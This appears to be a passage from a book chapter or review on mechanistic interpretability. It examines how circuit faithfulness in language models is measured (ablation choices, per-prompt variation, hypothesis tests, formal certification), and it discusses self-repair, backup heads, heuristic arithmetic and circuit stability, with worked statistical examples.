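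Here too, how often a step occurs depends on how narrowly it is described. Only 200 of the 10,000 problems add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, so the lookup feature for that pair is relevant to 2% of them. "Look up the last digit of the sum" describes a step that could occur in all 10,000. The narrower feature is also useful outside arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where predicting the year 1995 in effect requires adding 36 to 1959. When they replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

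Outside such a narrow domain, a connection in the weights is much weaker evidence. Millions of features share the residual stream, and their vectors overlap, so unrelated features can have large virtual weights between them, which researchers call interference. Ameisen and colleagues examined the connections of 1,000 features over about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together. Some of those pairs might be active together in a larger sample, but many of the weights probably play no part in the model's normal behaviour.

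One remedy is to multiply each weight by how active the source feature is, on average, when the target is active too:

$$V_{st}^{\mathrm{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\, a_s\big]\, V_{st}.$$

Suppose the connection between two features has a weight of 5, but they are active together on only one token in a million. Another connection has a weight of 0.2, and its features are active together on one token in a hundred. If the source's activation is 1 whenever both features are active, the second connection scores 400 times higher. The method helps find regular connections, but by design it gives rare ones low scores. It also misses connections through which one feature regularly prevents another from activating, because the two are then seldom active together.

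Because of interference, a traced path can be a coincidence. A strange prompt might activate two features that almost never occur together, and an accidental weight between them might then change the answer. An attribution graph would show this path, and ablating either feature would confirm that the path mattered. The graph would correctly explain that answer, but the path would be closer to one of Glennan's ephemeral mechanisms than to a circuit.

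A path traced on one prompt may be enough for someone investigating a single harmful answer. A claim about a circuit needs fresh prompts, but a modest number can rule out a coincidence. If the path reappears on all of 20 randomly drawn paraphrases, we can be 95% confident that it occurs on at least 86% of such paraphrases, since $0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$. If it appears on none of them, we can be equally confident that it occurs on fewer than 14%. The original prompt shouldn't count towards the 20, because that is where researchers found the path.

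## On how many inputs does a circuit do its job?

After choosing a circuit, researchers can hold it fixed and count the prompts on which it works. More often they report its average faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that remains when they ablate everything else. Suppose a circuit for the "Mary" task has an average faithfulness of 0.9 over 100 prompts, and the full model prefers the right name on all of them. Very different results on the individual prompts could produce that average.

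| Circuit's scores on 100 prompts | Prompts where it prefers the right name | Prompts where its logit gap is within 20% of the model's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on every prompt | 100 | 100 |
| 1 on 90 prompts, 0 on 10 | 90 | 90 |
| 1.4 on 50 prompts, 0.4 on 50 | 100 | 0 |

A circuit that scores 0.9 on every prompt is slightly weak but completely regular. A circuit that scores 0 on ten prompts favours neither name on those prompts, and anyone relying on it would want to know what the ten have in common. A circuit that alternates between 1.4 and 0.4 always favours the right name but never matches the model, and its errors mostly cancel in the average.

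The two right-hand columns use different standards for doing the job. To apply the stricter one, let $g_M(x)$ be the full model's logit gap on prompt $x$, and $g_C(x)$ the gap when the circuit runs alone. The share of prompts on which they match is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,|g_C(x_i)-g_M(x_i)|\le\delta\,\big].$$

Researchers have to choose the tolerance $\delta$, but errors in opposite directions can no longer cancel.

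### The same circuit under different ablations

Any count of the inputs on which a circuit does its job depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the network. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows how much this matters for the "Mary" circuit. To get their figure of 87%, Wang and colleagues ablated whole attention heads, replaced their activations with averages, and treated each token position separately.

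The score depended on each of these choices. Ablating single connections instead of whole heads raised it substantially. Using activations from another prompt instead of averages lowered it, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads. Scores also fell when the test did not distinguish between positions. Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, so the test that best fits their claim ablates connections and keeps positions separate. The median score on that test was well over 100%.

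A circuit for recalling which sport an athlete plays, in Pythia-2.8B, shows a more dramatic difference. There are three possible sports, so guessing would be right a third of the time. With activations from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, the circuit's accuracy was 0%, because the replacements bring in information about the wrong sport. With average activations, it did far better. (The researchers who proposed this circuit wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find everything the task needs, so the low score doesn't refute them.)

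Miller and colleagues also explain why ACDC did badly on two tiny transformers with known circuits when it used activations from corrupted prompts. The list of correct edges assumed zero ablation. For one transformer, the list included an edge that carries only token positions, which are the same for every prompt. Swapping in another prompt's activation leaves that information intact, so the edge seems useless. When they scored the results against the edges that such swaps can detect, ACDC and two other methods recovered both circuits perfectly. They conclude that the ablation partly determines the task, and that a circuit isn't well defined until researchers specify the ablation.

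### Variation between prompts

The "Mary" circuit's score still varied widely from prompt to prompt when the ablation stayed the same. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. They found similarly high variation in a circuit that completes the documentation of Python functions.

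The extreme scores probably come mostly from dividing by very small numbers. If the model prefers the right name by a gap of only 0.01 on some prompt, and the circuit's gap is 2, the score is 20,000%. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the difference between the gaps instead of their ratio. That wouldn't remove the spread in the middle half of the scores, which a few outliers can't cause.

Small denominators also affect the average. Wang and colleagues averaged the gaps first and then divided, while averaging the prompts' own percentages gives a substantially higher score. If $r = g_C/g_M$ is the score on one prompt, the two are related by

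$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[g_C]}{\mathbb{E}[g_M]} = \mathbb{E}[r] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g_M, r)}{\mathbb{E}[g_M]}.$$

The left side was smaller, so the covariance must be negative. The circuit therefore tends to score highest on prompts where the model's own preference is weak, though a few extreme prompts alone could produce this result.

Some of the variation follows the order of the names, with systematically higher scores on prompts that mention the right name second ("When John and Mary went to the store, John...") than on prompts that mention it first. Testing the circuit only on the half of Wang and colleagues' prompts that mention it second could therefore have made the circuit look noticeably better than testing it only on the other half.

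### Formal hypothesis tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, ask whether known circuits have the properties of an ideal circuit. They tested two synthetic circuits, which come from programs compiled into a transformer's weights, and four that researchers had found in trained models. Two of these four are the "Mary" circuit and GPT-2 small's circuit for completing a date range with a later year. The other two, from small transformers, are a circuit for Python documentation and an induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence (after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", the next token should be "ley").

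Their equivalence test is the closest to a count of successes. If a circuit really matches the model, each should outperform the other on about half the prompts. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the circuit's task score on a prompt minus the model's. The hypothesis under test is

$$\left|P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac12\right| < \epsilon,$$

with $\epsilon = 0.1$, so a circuit passes unless the evidence puts its share of wins outside 40–60%.

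An independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's scores still vary with the full model's. If they do, some of the information the task needs lies outside the circuit. A minimality test checks the circuit for unnecessary edges. It adds random paths to the circuit, measures how much the score changes when an edge from one of those paths is removed, and uses those changes as a baseline for judging the circuit's own edges.

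| Circuit | Prompts on which it outperforms the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 3% | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| "Mary" | 24% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Later year | 7% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Python documentation | 10% | Fails | Fails | Unclear |

The synthetic circuits passed every test. The last entry is unclear because Shi and colleagues list the Python circuit as minimal in their main results, but report in an appendix that fewer than half its edges matter significantly more than the baseline. Two of the other circuits are clearly not minimal, since about half the edges in the later-year circuit and a fifth of those in the "Mary" circuit could be removed without much loss of faithfulness.

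The equivalence test measures how often the circuit's gap is smaller than the model's, regardless of the size of the difference, so the low percentages don't mean that the circuits usually fail. A circuit whose gap was 0.01 too small on every prompt would fail the test, while one whose gap was 3 too large on half the prompts and 3 too small on the rest would pass. The "Mary" circuit is weaker than the model on roughly three prompts in four, so its errors aren't evenly balanced around the model's behaviour.

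A circuit can also pass because the sample is too small. A circuit that outperforms the model on 30% of prompts passes with 6 wins in 20 prompts, where the p-value is about 0.26, but fails with 60 wins in 200, where it is below 0.01. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference.

The four circuits look better when compared with random circuits. The "Mary" and later-year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, presumably because even a random circuit that large often lacks an edge that matters. This comparison measured faithfulness by squaring the difference in score on each prompt before averaging, so errors couldn't cancel. These circuits are clearly much better than chance, but they could still be wrong on many prompts.

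### When the prompt repeats both names

All these tests used the kind of prompt on which researchers had found the circuit. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) changed the prompts so that the "Mary" circuit should fail. The circuit supposedly discards the name that occurs twice. Just before the clause in which John hands over the drink, they added a remark that Mary was happy. Both names then occur twice, so the rule gives no answer. A further version also adds "Mary sat on a bench", which makes the right name the most frequent one.

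They generated 200 prompts of each kind and measured the average logit gap. The number in brackets is the circuit's gap as a fraction of the model's.

| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once, "John" twice | 3.48 | 3.12 (0.90) | |
| Both names twice | 2.12 | 2.72 (1.29) | 1.62 (0.77) |
| "Mary" three times, "John" twice | 1.23 | 3.17 (2.59) | 0.97 (0.79) |

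The model's preference for "Mary" weakened, as expected, but the circuit's preference hardly changed, and the circuit chose the right name almost every time. Nainani and colleagues traced this apparently excellent regularity on unfamiliar prompts to the way they had to test the circuit.

On the original prompts, "John" is the only repeated name, so the circuit includes only the connections that carry the repetition signal from the second "John". On the altered prompts, "Mary" is also repeated, but the connections that would carry the signal from the second "Mary" are outside the circuit, so the test ablates them. The S-inhibition heads therefore receive a signal only about "John", and the name movers copy "Mary". In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "Mary" and the second "John". In the isolated circuit, it attends to the second "John"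 more than twice as much as to the second "Mary".

A circuit that gets every answer right may still not match the model, so it is better to compare the two prompt by prompt. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 23% of similar prompts. A circuit that always preferred the right name would disagree with the model on that 23%.

Nainani and colleagues then looked for the circuit the model uses when both names occur twice. The circuit's gap came closest to the model's when they restored ten edges that carry information from the second "Mary" to the heads that detect repetition. For prompts with a third "Mary", they restored ten more. They searched the rest of the model by path patching but found no new heads to add. Both new circuits contain all 26 heads and all 110 edges of the original. The original edges make up 92% of the edges in the circuit for two "Mary"s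 and 85% in the circuit for three.

This is good evidence that the model uses the same heads on both kinds of prompt, but much weaker evidence that the heads carry out the same procedure, since discarding the repeated name can't explain how the model chooses between two repeated names. The choice may depend partly on word order. Both the model and the extended circuit did better when the right name came first, and head 2.2 attended mostly to whichever name came first. Nainani and colleagues leave the rest of the explanation to future work.

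They also write that the model prefers the right name about 89% of the time when both names occur twice. That figure appears to come from the average gap of 2.12, because $1/(1+e^{-2.12}) \approx 0.89$. But the formula gives the right name's share of the probability on a prompt with that gap, not the share of prompts on which the model is right. If the gap were 2.12 on every prompt, the model would prefer the right name on all of them.

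Some circuits score above 1 because they omit parts that work against the right answer, as on the benchmark. That is probably why one circuit in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) has a logit gap 3.48 times the full model's on one kind of garden-path sentence (a sentence that leads readers toward a wrong interpretation partway through).

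### Proofs that cover every input

Sampling can always miss a kind of input on which the circuit fails. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a defined set, but so far only for very small networks.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one layer, one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. The head attends much more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. The task has only $64^4$ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so a computer can check them all. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of them.

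Checking every input takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations, but knowing the mechanism allows a shorter proof. For the input 12, 50, 7, 31, the proof uses simpler sequences that have the same maximum, 50, and the same last number, 31, and contain at most one other number from the input. If the model is right on all of these, it must also be right on the original, roughly because the head's output is a weighted average of what it reads at each position. This proof needs about $2^{25}$ operations, four million times fewer, and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.

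The guarantee allows about 790,000 wrong answers per model, although the real average is about 13,000. Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees. Using more of the mechanism reduced the work to about $2^{21}$ operations but lowered the guaranteed accuracy to 70.2%, and one version guaranteed only 0.0003%. The bounds are loose because a proof must use the most harmful possible value for anything it doesn't explain. When a proof simplifies several matrices in a row, its bound must cover the case where the small errors add up in the worst way, although the real error may be orders of magnitude smaller.

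These bounds are on the accuracy of the whole model, so they give only some indirect evidence about the faithfulness of a circuit. Gross and colleagues found that one family of proofs gave tighter bounds for models whose attention was closer to the simplified description. An explanation that leaves out something important should generally lead to a poor bound, but a poor bound can also come from a clumsy proof.

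### Certifying a circuit near a few images

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, do put guarantees on circuits, in small image networks. They choose three reference images and consider every image that differs from one of them by at most $\epsilon$ at each pixel. A circuit passes if its logit for the right class stays within $\delta$ of the full network's on all of these images. (One network outputs a number instead of a class, so there they compare the numbers.)

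The check joins the network and the circuit into a single network with a shared input. A verification program then calculates limits on how far apart the two outputs can be. At each step, the search for a circuit removes a component only if the program can show that the remaining circuit still passes. The results were compared with circuits from an ordinary search, which tests only the three images themselves.

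| Images | Components in the network | Ordinary circuits that pass | Average size, ordinary | Average size, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 19% | 12.6 | 15.8 |
| Airport runways | 8 filters | 10% | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28% | 28.9 | 29.6 |
| Everyday objects and animals | 72 filters | 47% | 16.5 | 19.2 |

All the certified circuits pass by construction and are only slightly larger, but they take much longer to find. A digit circuit takes about ten minutes, compared with a fraction of a second.

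The 19% for digits is the share of circuits that stayed within the limit on every image in the region. A circuit that failed might still work on almost all of those images. The share depends on the criterion. When Hadad and colleagues required only that the right class keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up, 73% of the ordinary digit circuits passed.

The regions are also small, with a radius of $\epsilon = 0.01$ in the digit results. At 0.05, none of the ordinary circuits passed, and the certified ones needed 28.75 of the 31 neurons on average. A circuit that includes nearly every neuron is bound to be faithful, but it explains very little. Even at the smaller radius, each certificate covers only the regions around three images, and another three may need a different circuit.

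The same technique can vary the ablation instead of the image. Hadad and colleagues required the circuit to stay faithful for every set of values that the ablated neurons could take on images in a region. Only 58% of the digit circuits found with zero ablation and 56% of those found with mean ablation passed. Certified circuits were slightly smaller, averaging 17 neurons instead of 19 or 20. This partly addresses Miller and colleagues' concern about arbitrary ablations, at least for replacement values from a defined region.

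Neither approach transfers easily to the "Mary" circuit. Slightly changing the vectors that represent words usually doesn't produce another sentence, whereas slightly changing every pixel of an image produces another image. A proof about all prompts would need an exact definition of which prompts count, and nobody has one for English sentences that repeat a name.

### What a sample can show

For language models, researchers therefore have to rely on samples of prompts. A circuit that fails on 1% of prompts would succeed on all 300 independently sampled prompts only about 5% of the time, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$. If a circuit succeeds on all 300, researchers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no more than about 1%.

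The upper limit on the failure rate after $n$ successes and no failures is about $3/n$. Lowering it to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 prompts without a failure. Failures raise the limit quickly. With 5 failures in 300 prompts, the observed rate is 1.7%, but the true rate could be as high as 3.5%.

The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, which is doubtful when researchers generate them from templates. With Wang and colleagues' 15 templates, a sample of 300 would contain about 20 prompts from each. If failures depend on the names, the 300 prompts may be nearly independent. If failures depend on the wording of the template, the researchers have in effect run only 15 tests. If all 15 tests succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as 18%, and that figure assumes that the templates are a random sample of possible wordings.

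The limit on the failure rate also applies only to the distribution that the prompts came from. Suppose a circuit never fails on prompts like those from the templates, but a tenth of the prompts in real use are of another kind, on which it fails half the time. Its failure rate in real use is then 5%, and testing more prompts from the templates would only make researchers more confident in an estimate that is too low.

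### What to report

Miller and colleagues urge researchers to evaluate circuits in the worst case as well as on average. Plotting $g_C - g_M$ for every prompt would largely accomplish this, and researchers who have calculated an average already have the data. Researchers should also state which ablation they used and match it to their claim. For example, they should test a circuit defined by connections by ablating connections. They should also report how often the circuit and the model prefer the same name, counting the prompts the model gets right separately from those it gets wrong. On Nainani and colleagues' altered prompts, those counts would have shown that the circuit was right more often than the model.

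Finding a circuit's worst results takes a reasonably large sample. Among 300 independent prompts, the lowest score has a 95% chance of falling within the bottom 1% of the distribution, by the same calculation as before. With 20 prompts, the chance is only 18%. Printing the worst prompts in full also helps, because a percentile doesn't show what went wrong.

A second set of prompts should differ from the first in ways that shouldn't matter if the proposed mechanism is right, such as the word that joins the names, or in ways that should make the mechanism fail, such as repeating both names. Researchers should choose these changes before seeing any results and make them one at a time so they can tell which one matters. If the prompts in the first set on which the circuit does worst seem to share a property, researchers can write new prompts with that property and check whether the circuit fails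 on those too.

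## Does the behaviour always come from the same circuit?

A circuit can succeed every time it operates and still account for only a small part of a behaviour, because the network may also produce that behaviour by other routes. For the "Mary" circuit, Krickel's reverse regularity is the share of GPT-2 small's right answers that this circuit produced.

Ablating a circuit and counting how many right answers disappear can understate how often the behaviour normally comes from that circuit, because other heads may compensate. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the gap between the two names' logits fell by only 5% because backup name movers took over. They identified these eight backup heads by looking for the largest direct effects on the logits after the ablation.

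While the name movers are intact, four of the eight backups closely resemble them. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both. The last two copy the wrong name, even though they help produce the right answer when the name movers are disabled. One of them prefers the first "John" and copies it, and the other seems to track the subjects of clauses and copies the second "John".

"Backup" may also be a misleading name. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, report that on more varied text these heads sometimes move names without any ablation. They also start moving names when researchers feed them the residual stream that the name movers read. Perhaps the backup heads and the name movers respond to the same signal, and the name movers, which come earlier, usually cancel it after acting on it.

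Measuring faithfulness doesn't show whether the backups belong in the circuit. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit without the backups or the heads that work against the right name. Its average logit gap was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's differed by 0.46.

### Self-repair in other models

When a component is ablated, later components often make up for it. Researchers call this self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied it in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

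Researchers measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the answer's logit, with every other component held fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, though it should be at least as large because ablation also disrupts whatever relies on the layer.

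In McGrath and colleagues' examples, ablating one attention layer made a single later attention layer add much more to the answer's logit, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several MLP layers that normally lower the answer's logit also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. DeepMind trained this Chinchilla model without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, though it may still contribute in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training might occasionally break components by accident and so reward robustness even without dropout.

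Rushing and Nanda looked at single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after ablation and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$.

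One cause involves no other head or neuron. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length, a step called LayerNorm. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number, $S'$, and amplifies everything that remains. If nothing else responds, the change is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}.$$

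Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The amplification adds 0.3 and removing the head subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. This is less than half of the head's contribution, although no other component has changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm compensates for about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They looked only at the tokens where each head matters most and capped extreme values, and they treat the figure as rough.

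A second cause of self-repair is that some neurons normally subtract part of what a head writes, so they subtract less when the head writes nothing. The neurons responsible change from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten biggest contributors to self-repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

Self-repair also varies widely from token to token. When the same head is ablated, later components may restore almost none of its lost effect on one token and more than all of it on another, in which case ablation improves the prediction. One head in Pythia-410M had a considerable direct effect on many tokens, but the size of that effect poorly predicted the result of ablating the head. Researchers therefore can't use an average such as 70% to correct each ablation result.

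Rushing and Nanda also discuss a more speculative explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, many components successively refine the prediction of the next token, and if one head doesn't make a refinement, a later head that can make it will. This would explain the backup name movers well. It also fits a head in GPT-2 Medium that contributes less when researchers add its own output to its input, as if the refinement had already been made. But heads that attend to the previous token, and the induction heads that depend on them, don't seem to have replacements, so the hypothesis probably doesn't cover every kind of head.

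### What ablation misses

Whether ablation understates what a component ordinarily does depends on the kind of repair. In an invented example, a head adds 1 to the right answer's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.3.

| Kind of repair | Later components, normal run | Later components, head ablated | Total, normal run | Total, head ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
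| Erasure | −0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

If the head has a backup, it is responsible for the whole contribution in a normal run, and the drop of 0.3 badly understates its role. If later components erase most of what the head writes in a normal run, 0.3 is a fair measure of its net contribution. Both cases give a direct effect of 1 and the same ablation result, so researchers have to look at what the later components write in the normal run to tell them apart.

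Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, show that cancellation of this kind is common even without ablation. They measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In five of the seven model families they studied, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the average was about −0.2. If the two vectors are equally long, this means the later layer cancels about a fifth of what the earlier one added.

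The correction grows roughly in proportion to the earlier layer's output, so weakening a layer should also weaken the correction that follows it. Some of what looks like self-repair in these models may therefore be a reduction in this correction. Patrawala and colleagues did not find this pattern in GPT-2, so it is unlikely to explain the backup name movers.

The backup case is an example of what philosophers call preemption. If two people throw stones at a bottle and the first stone breaks it, the first thrower broke the bottle, even though the second stone would have broken it a moment later. Asking whether the bottle would have survived without the first throw wrongly suggests that the first thrower didn't break it. Similarly, McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for an output lies with the layer that acts in the intact network or with the parts that compensate after ablation.

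Reverse regularity is measured on the intact network. A head that moves names only after the main circuit is ablated produces none of the correct answers in the intact network, so its reverse share is zero. An engineer who wants to stop the behaviour still has to account for that head, because it will become active as soon as she disables the main circuit.

Path patching reduces the problem because it freezes the other heads, so the backups can't respond. Even then, several heads often contribute to the same answer. If two routes each add 3 to the logit gap and nothing else affects it, removing either still leaves the right name ahead. A rule that credits a route only when removing it changes the answer would then credit neither. It would be better to report how much each route contributed on every prompt than to assign each answer to a single route.

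Self-repair interferes less with the search for circuits. Rushing and Nanda point out that the search only has to separate important components from unimportant ones, and a very important component usually still looks important after partial repair. Uneven repair is more likely to push components near the cut-off to the wrong side of it.

### Arithmetic with many narrow rules

Some behaviours ordinarily use several routes. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of narrow rules rather than one general procedure. For example, it assigns one neuron in layer 30 to two rules, one for results between 4 and 6 and one for results with a particular pattern of digits. The three number tokens this neuron promotes most are "5", "005" and "05".

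If every rule were a separate mechanism, each would have a tiny reverse share, and "the arithmetic circuit" would refer to a collection of many mechanisms. By Krickel's standard, a rule could still be the main mechanism within its own context. A rule for results between 4 and 6 has such a context, because anyone can check whether the sum is in that range without looking at the network.

A rule isn't a mechanism for addition just because it operates in a particular context. On 2 + 3, a rule that promotes every number from 4 to 6 doesn't determine the answer. If a second rule promotes odd numbers, the two together give 5, which neither would give alone. The rules are then parts of one mechanism whose active parts change from sum to sum. They would be separate mechanisms if each could produce the full answer by itself in a different range.

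Experiments could distinguish these possibilities. If researchers ablate the rules for one range and the model fails only on sums in that range, the rules matter there. If they then keep only those rules and the model still answers correctly, the rules are sufficient for that range, which is good evidence that they are a separate mechanism. If the answers become less precise but stay in the right range, the rules probably supply only part of the answer.

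### Subnetworks that share a core

In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) tested whether a network contains several rival solutions to one task. They further trained BERT, an older language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A shortcut is to answer yes whenever the two sentences share most of their words. This works on most examples in the standard dataset but fails on "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor".

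Bhaskar and colleagues searched for subnetworks by training a mask over the attention heads and MLP layers. They repeated the search with 12 random seeds, removing half the components each time. All 12 subnetworks scored within about 3 percentage points of the full model on the standard dataset, but their accuracy on one kind of misleading example ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. The subnetworks also differed in which kind of misleading example they got right more often.

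| Subnetwork | Subject and object swapped | Clause taken from inside an "if" |
|---|---|---|
| No. 5 | 19.5% | 50.2% |
| No. 8 | 41.4% | 18.0% |

This looks like evidence of competing subnetworks, which researchers had used to explain some small networks trained on algorithmic tasks. In that explanation, a network contains separate solutions and generalises well if training eventually favours a good one.

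By contrast, Bhaskar and colleagues found nine heads that appeared in all 12 subnetworks, and in all 12 from a stricter search that removed 70% of the components. If the stricter search had chosen heads at random, the expected number common to all 12 would have been less than 0.0001. Four of the nine attend mainly to words that occur in both sentences, as the shortcut requires. The subnetworks from the stricter search answered 74–76% of the standard examples correctly but almost none of the misleading ones.

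Removing three of these heads from the full model reduced its accuracy on swapped subjects and objects from 86.7% to 3.6%, while accuracy on the standard dataset fell only from 83.3% to 80.4%. If the heads only carried out a bad shortcut, removing them should have improved accuracy on misleading examples. The rest of the model evidently uses the information about shared words to detect when shared words are misleading.

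The solutions overlap too much to be independent mechanisms. The context criterion suggests one mechanism with a shared core and extra parts that matter when relying on word overlap would give the wrong answer. Nainani and colleagues' extended "Mary" circuits are consistent with this interpretation.

The experiment doesn't show how often each subnetwork produces the answer. All 12 come from one trained model, and the differences between them depend on the random seed of the search, so they may be different ways of dividing the same computation. Measuring reverse shares would require checking which heads contribute on each example in the intact model.

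### Comparing circuits across subtasks

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposes a way to measure how much a model's circuit changes within a task. Researchers first divide the task into subtasks. They then find what Sun calls a soft circuit for each one, which keeps every edge and gives it a score instead of including some edges and discarding others. The score for an edge $e$ on subtask $s$ is the average change in the performance measure $L$ when researchers ablate the edge:

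$$c_s(e) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim s}\big[L(M_{\setminus e}(x),y)-L(M(x),y)\big].$$

To compare two subtasks, Sun ranks the edges by their scores on each and calculates Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. For example, if five edges rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one subtask and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on the other, $\rho$ is 0.8.

Two circuits count as $\alpha$-equivalent if their correlation is at least $\alpha$. A model is $\varepsilon$-circuit stable if the average correlation between randomly drawn subtasks exceeds $\varepsilon$ for every way of dividing the task that the researchers consider:

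$$\inf_{S\in\mathscr{P}}\;\mathbb{E}_{s,s'\sim S}\big[\rho(c_s,c_{s'})\big] > \varepsilon.$$

Here $\mathscr{P}$ is the collection of divisions, and the average gives common subtasks more weight than rare ones. Taking the lowest value over the divisions prevents a high value on one division from hiding instability on another.

Sun tested this on addition in Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google. Each number had between one and eight digits, which gave 64 subtasks. With $\alpha = 0.6$, they fell into about five families:

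- both numbers have the same number of digits
- the lengths differ by one digit
- the first number is longer
- the second number is longer
- the second number has a single digit

The number of families depends on the threshold. At 0.4 there was only one, and as the threshold approached 1 every subtask became its own family. So the addition circuits have a good deal in common, and the number of mechanisms depends on how different circuits must be to count as separate mechanisms. The lengths of the numbers are visible in the prompt, though, so they can serve as contexts in Krickel's sense.

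The families also correspond to differences in accuracy. Gemma tended to do better at addition when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. Both orders involve the same arithmetic and give the same result, so the gap can't come from one set of sums being harder. The gap and the difference between the circuits both suggest that the model hasn't learned to treat the two orders alike. Sun thinks unstable circuits may cause failures to generalise, but the evidence so far is correlational.

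A good model should sometimes use different circuits for similar prompts. Sun tested Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on logical expressions. If an expression contains only "not" and a truth value, adding brackets doesn't change the answer, but Phi-1.5 used measurably different circuits with and without them, and adding them reduced its performance by 40%. If the expression also contains "and", brackets can change the answer, so a good model should process the two versions differently. Phi-1.5 also used different circuits in this case, and its performance held up much better. To interpret a stability score, researchers must first know which prompts the model should process with the same procedure.

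The correlation can understate how much of their mechanism two subtasks share, because Spearman's $\rho$ gives the order of thousands of negligible edges as much weight as the order of the important ones. Gemma's graph has more than 79,000 edges, so two subtasks could share every important edge and still have a modest correlation because the rest rank almost at random. Sun also compared the top 200 components for some subtasks and found large overlaps within a family. Comparing two samples of the same subtask would show how much of the remaining difference is sampling noise.

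Sun also acknowledges that different circuits may carry out the same algorithm, and regards the measure's sensitivity to such duplicates as an advantage, since a model with fewer of them is simpler and may generalise better. That is a reason to prefer such a model, but it doesn't show that the duplicates follow different procedures. To test that, researchers would have to intervene on what each part represents.

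### Many circuits that pass the same tests

Asking which circuit produced an answer assumes that researchers can tell one circuit from another. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. They borrow the term "identifiability" from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if the data allow only one value. An explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests.

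Their first example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR. This function takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A network could build XOR from simpler logic in many ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or it could check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and return 1 if either holds.

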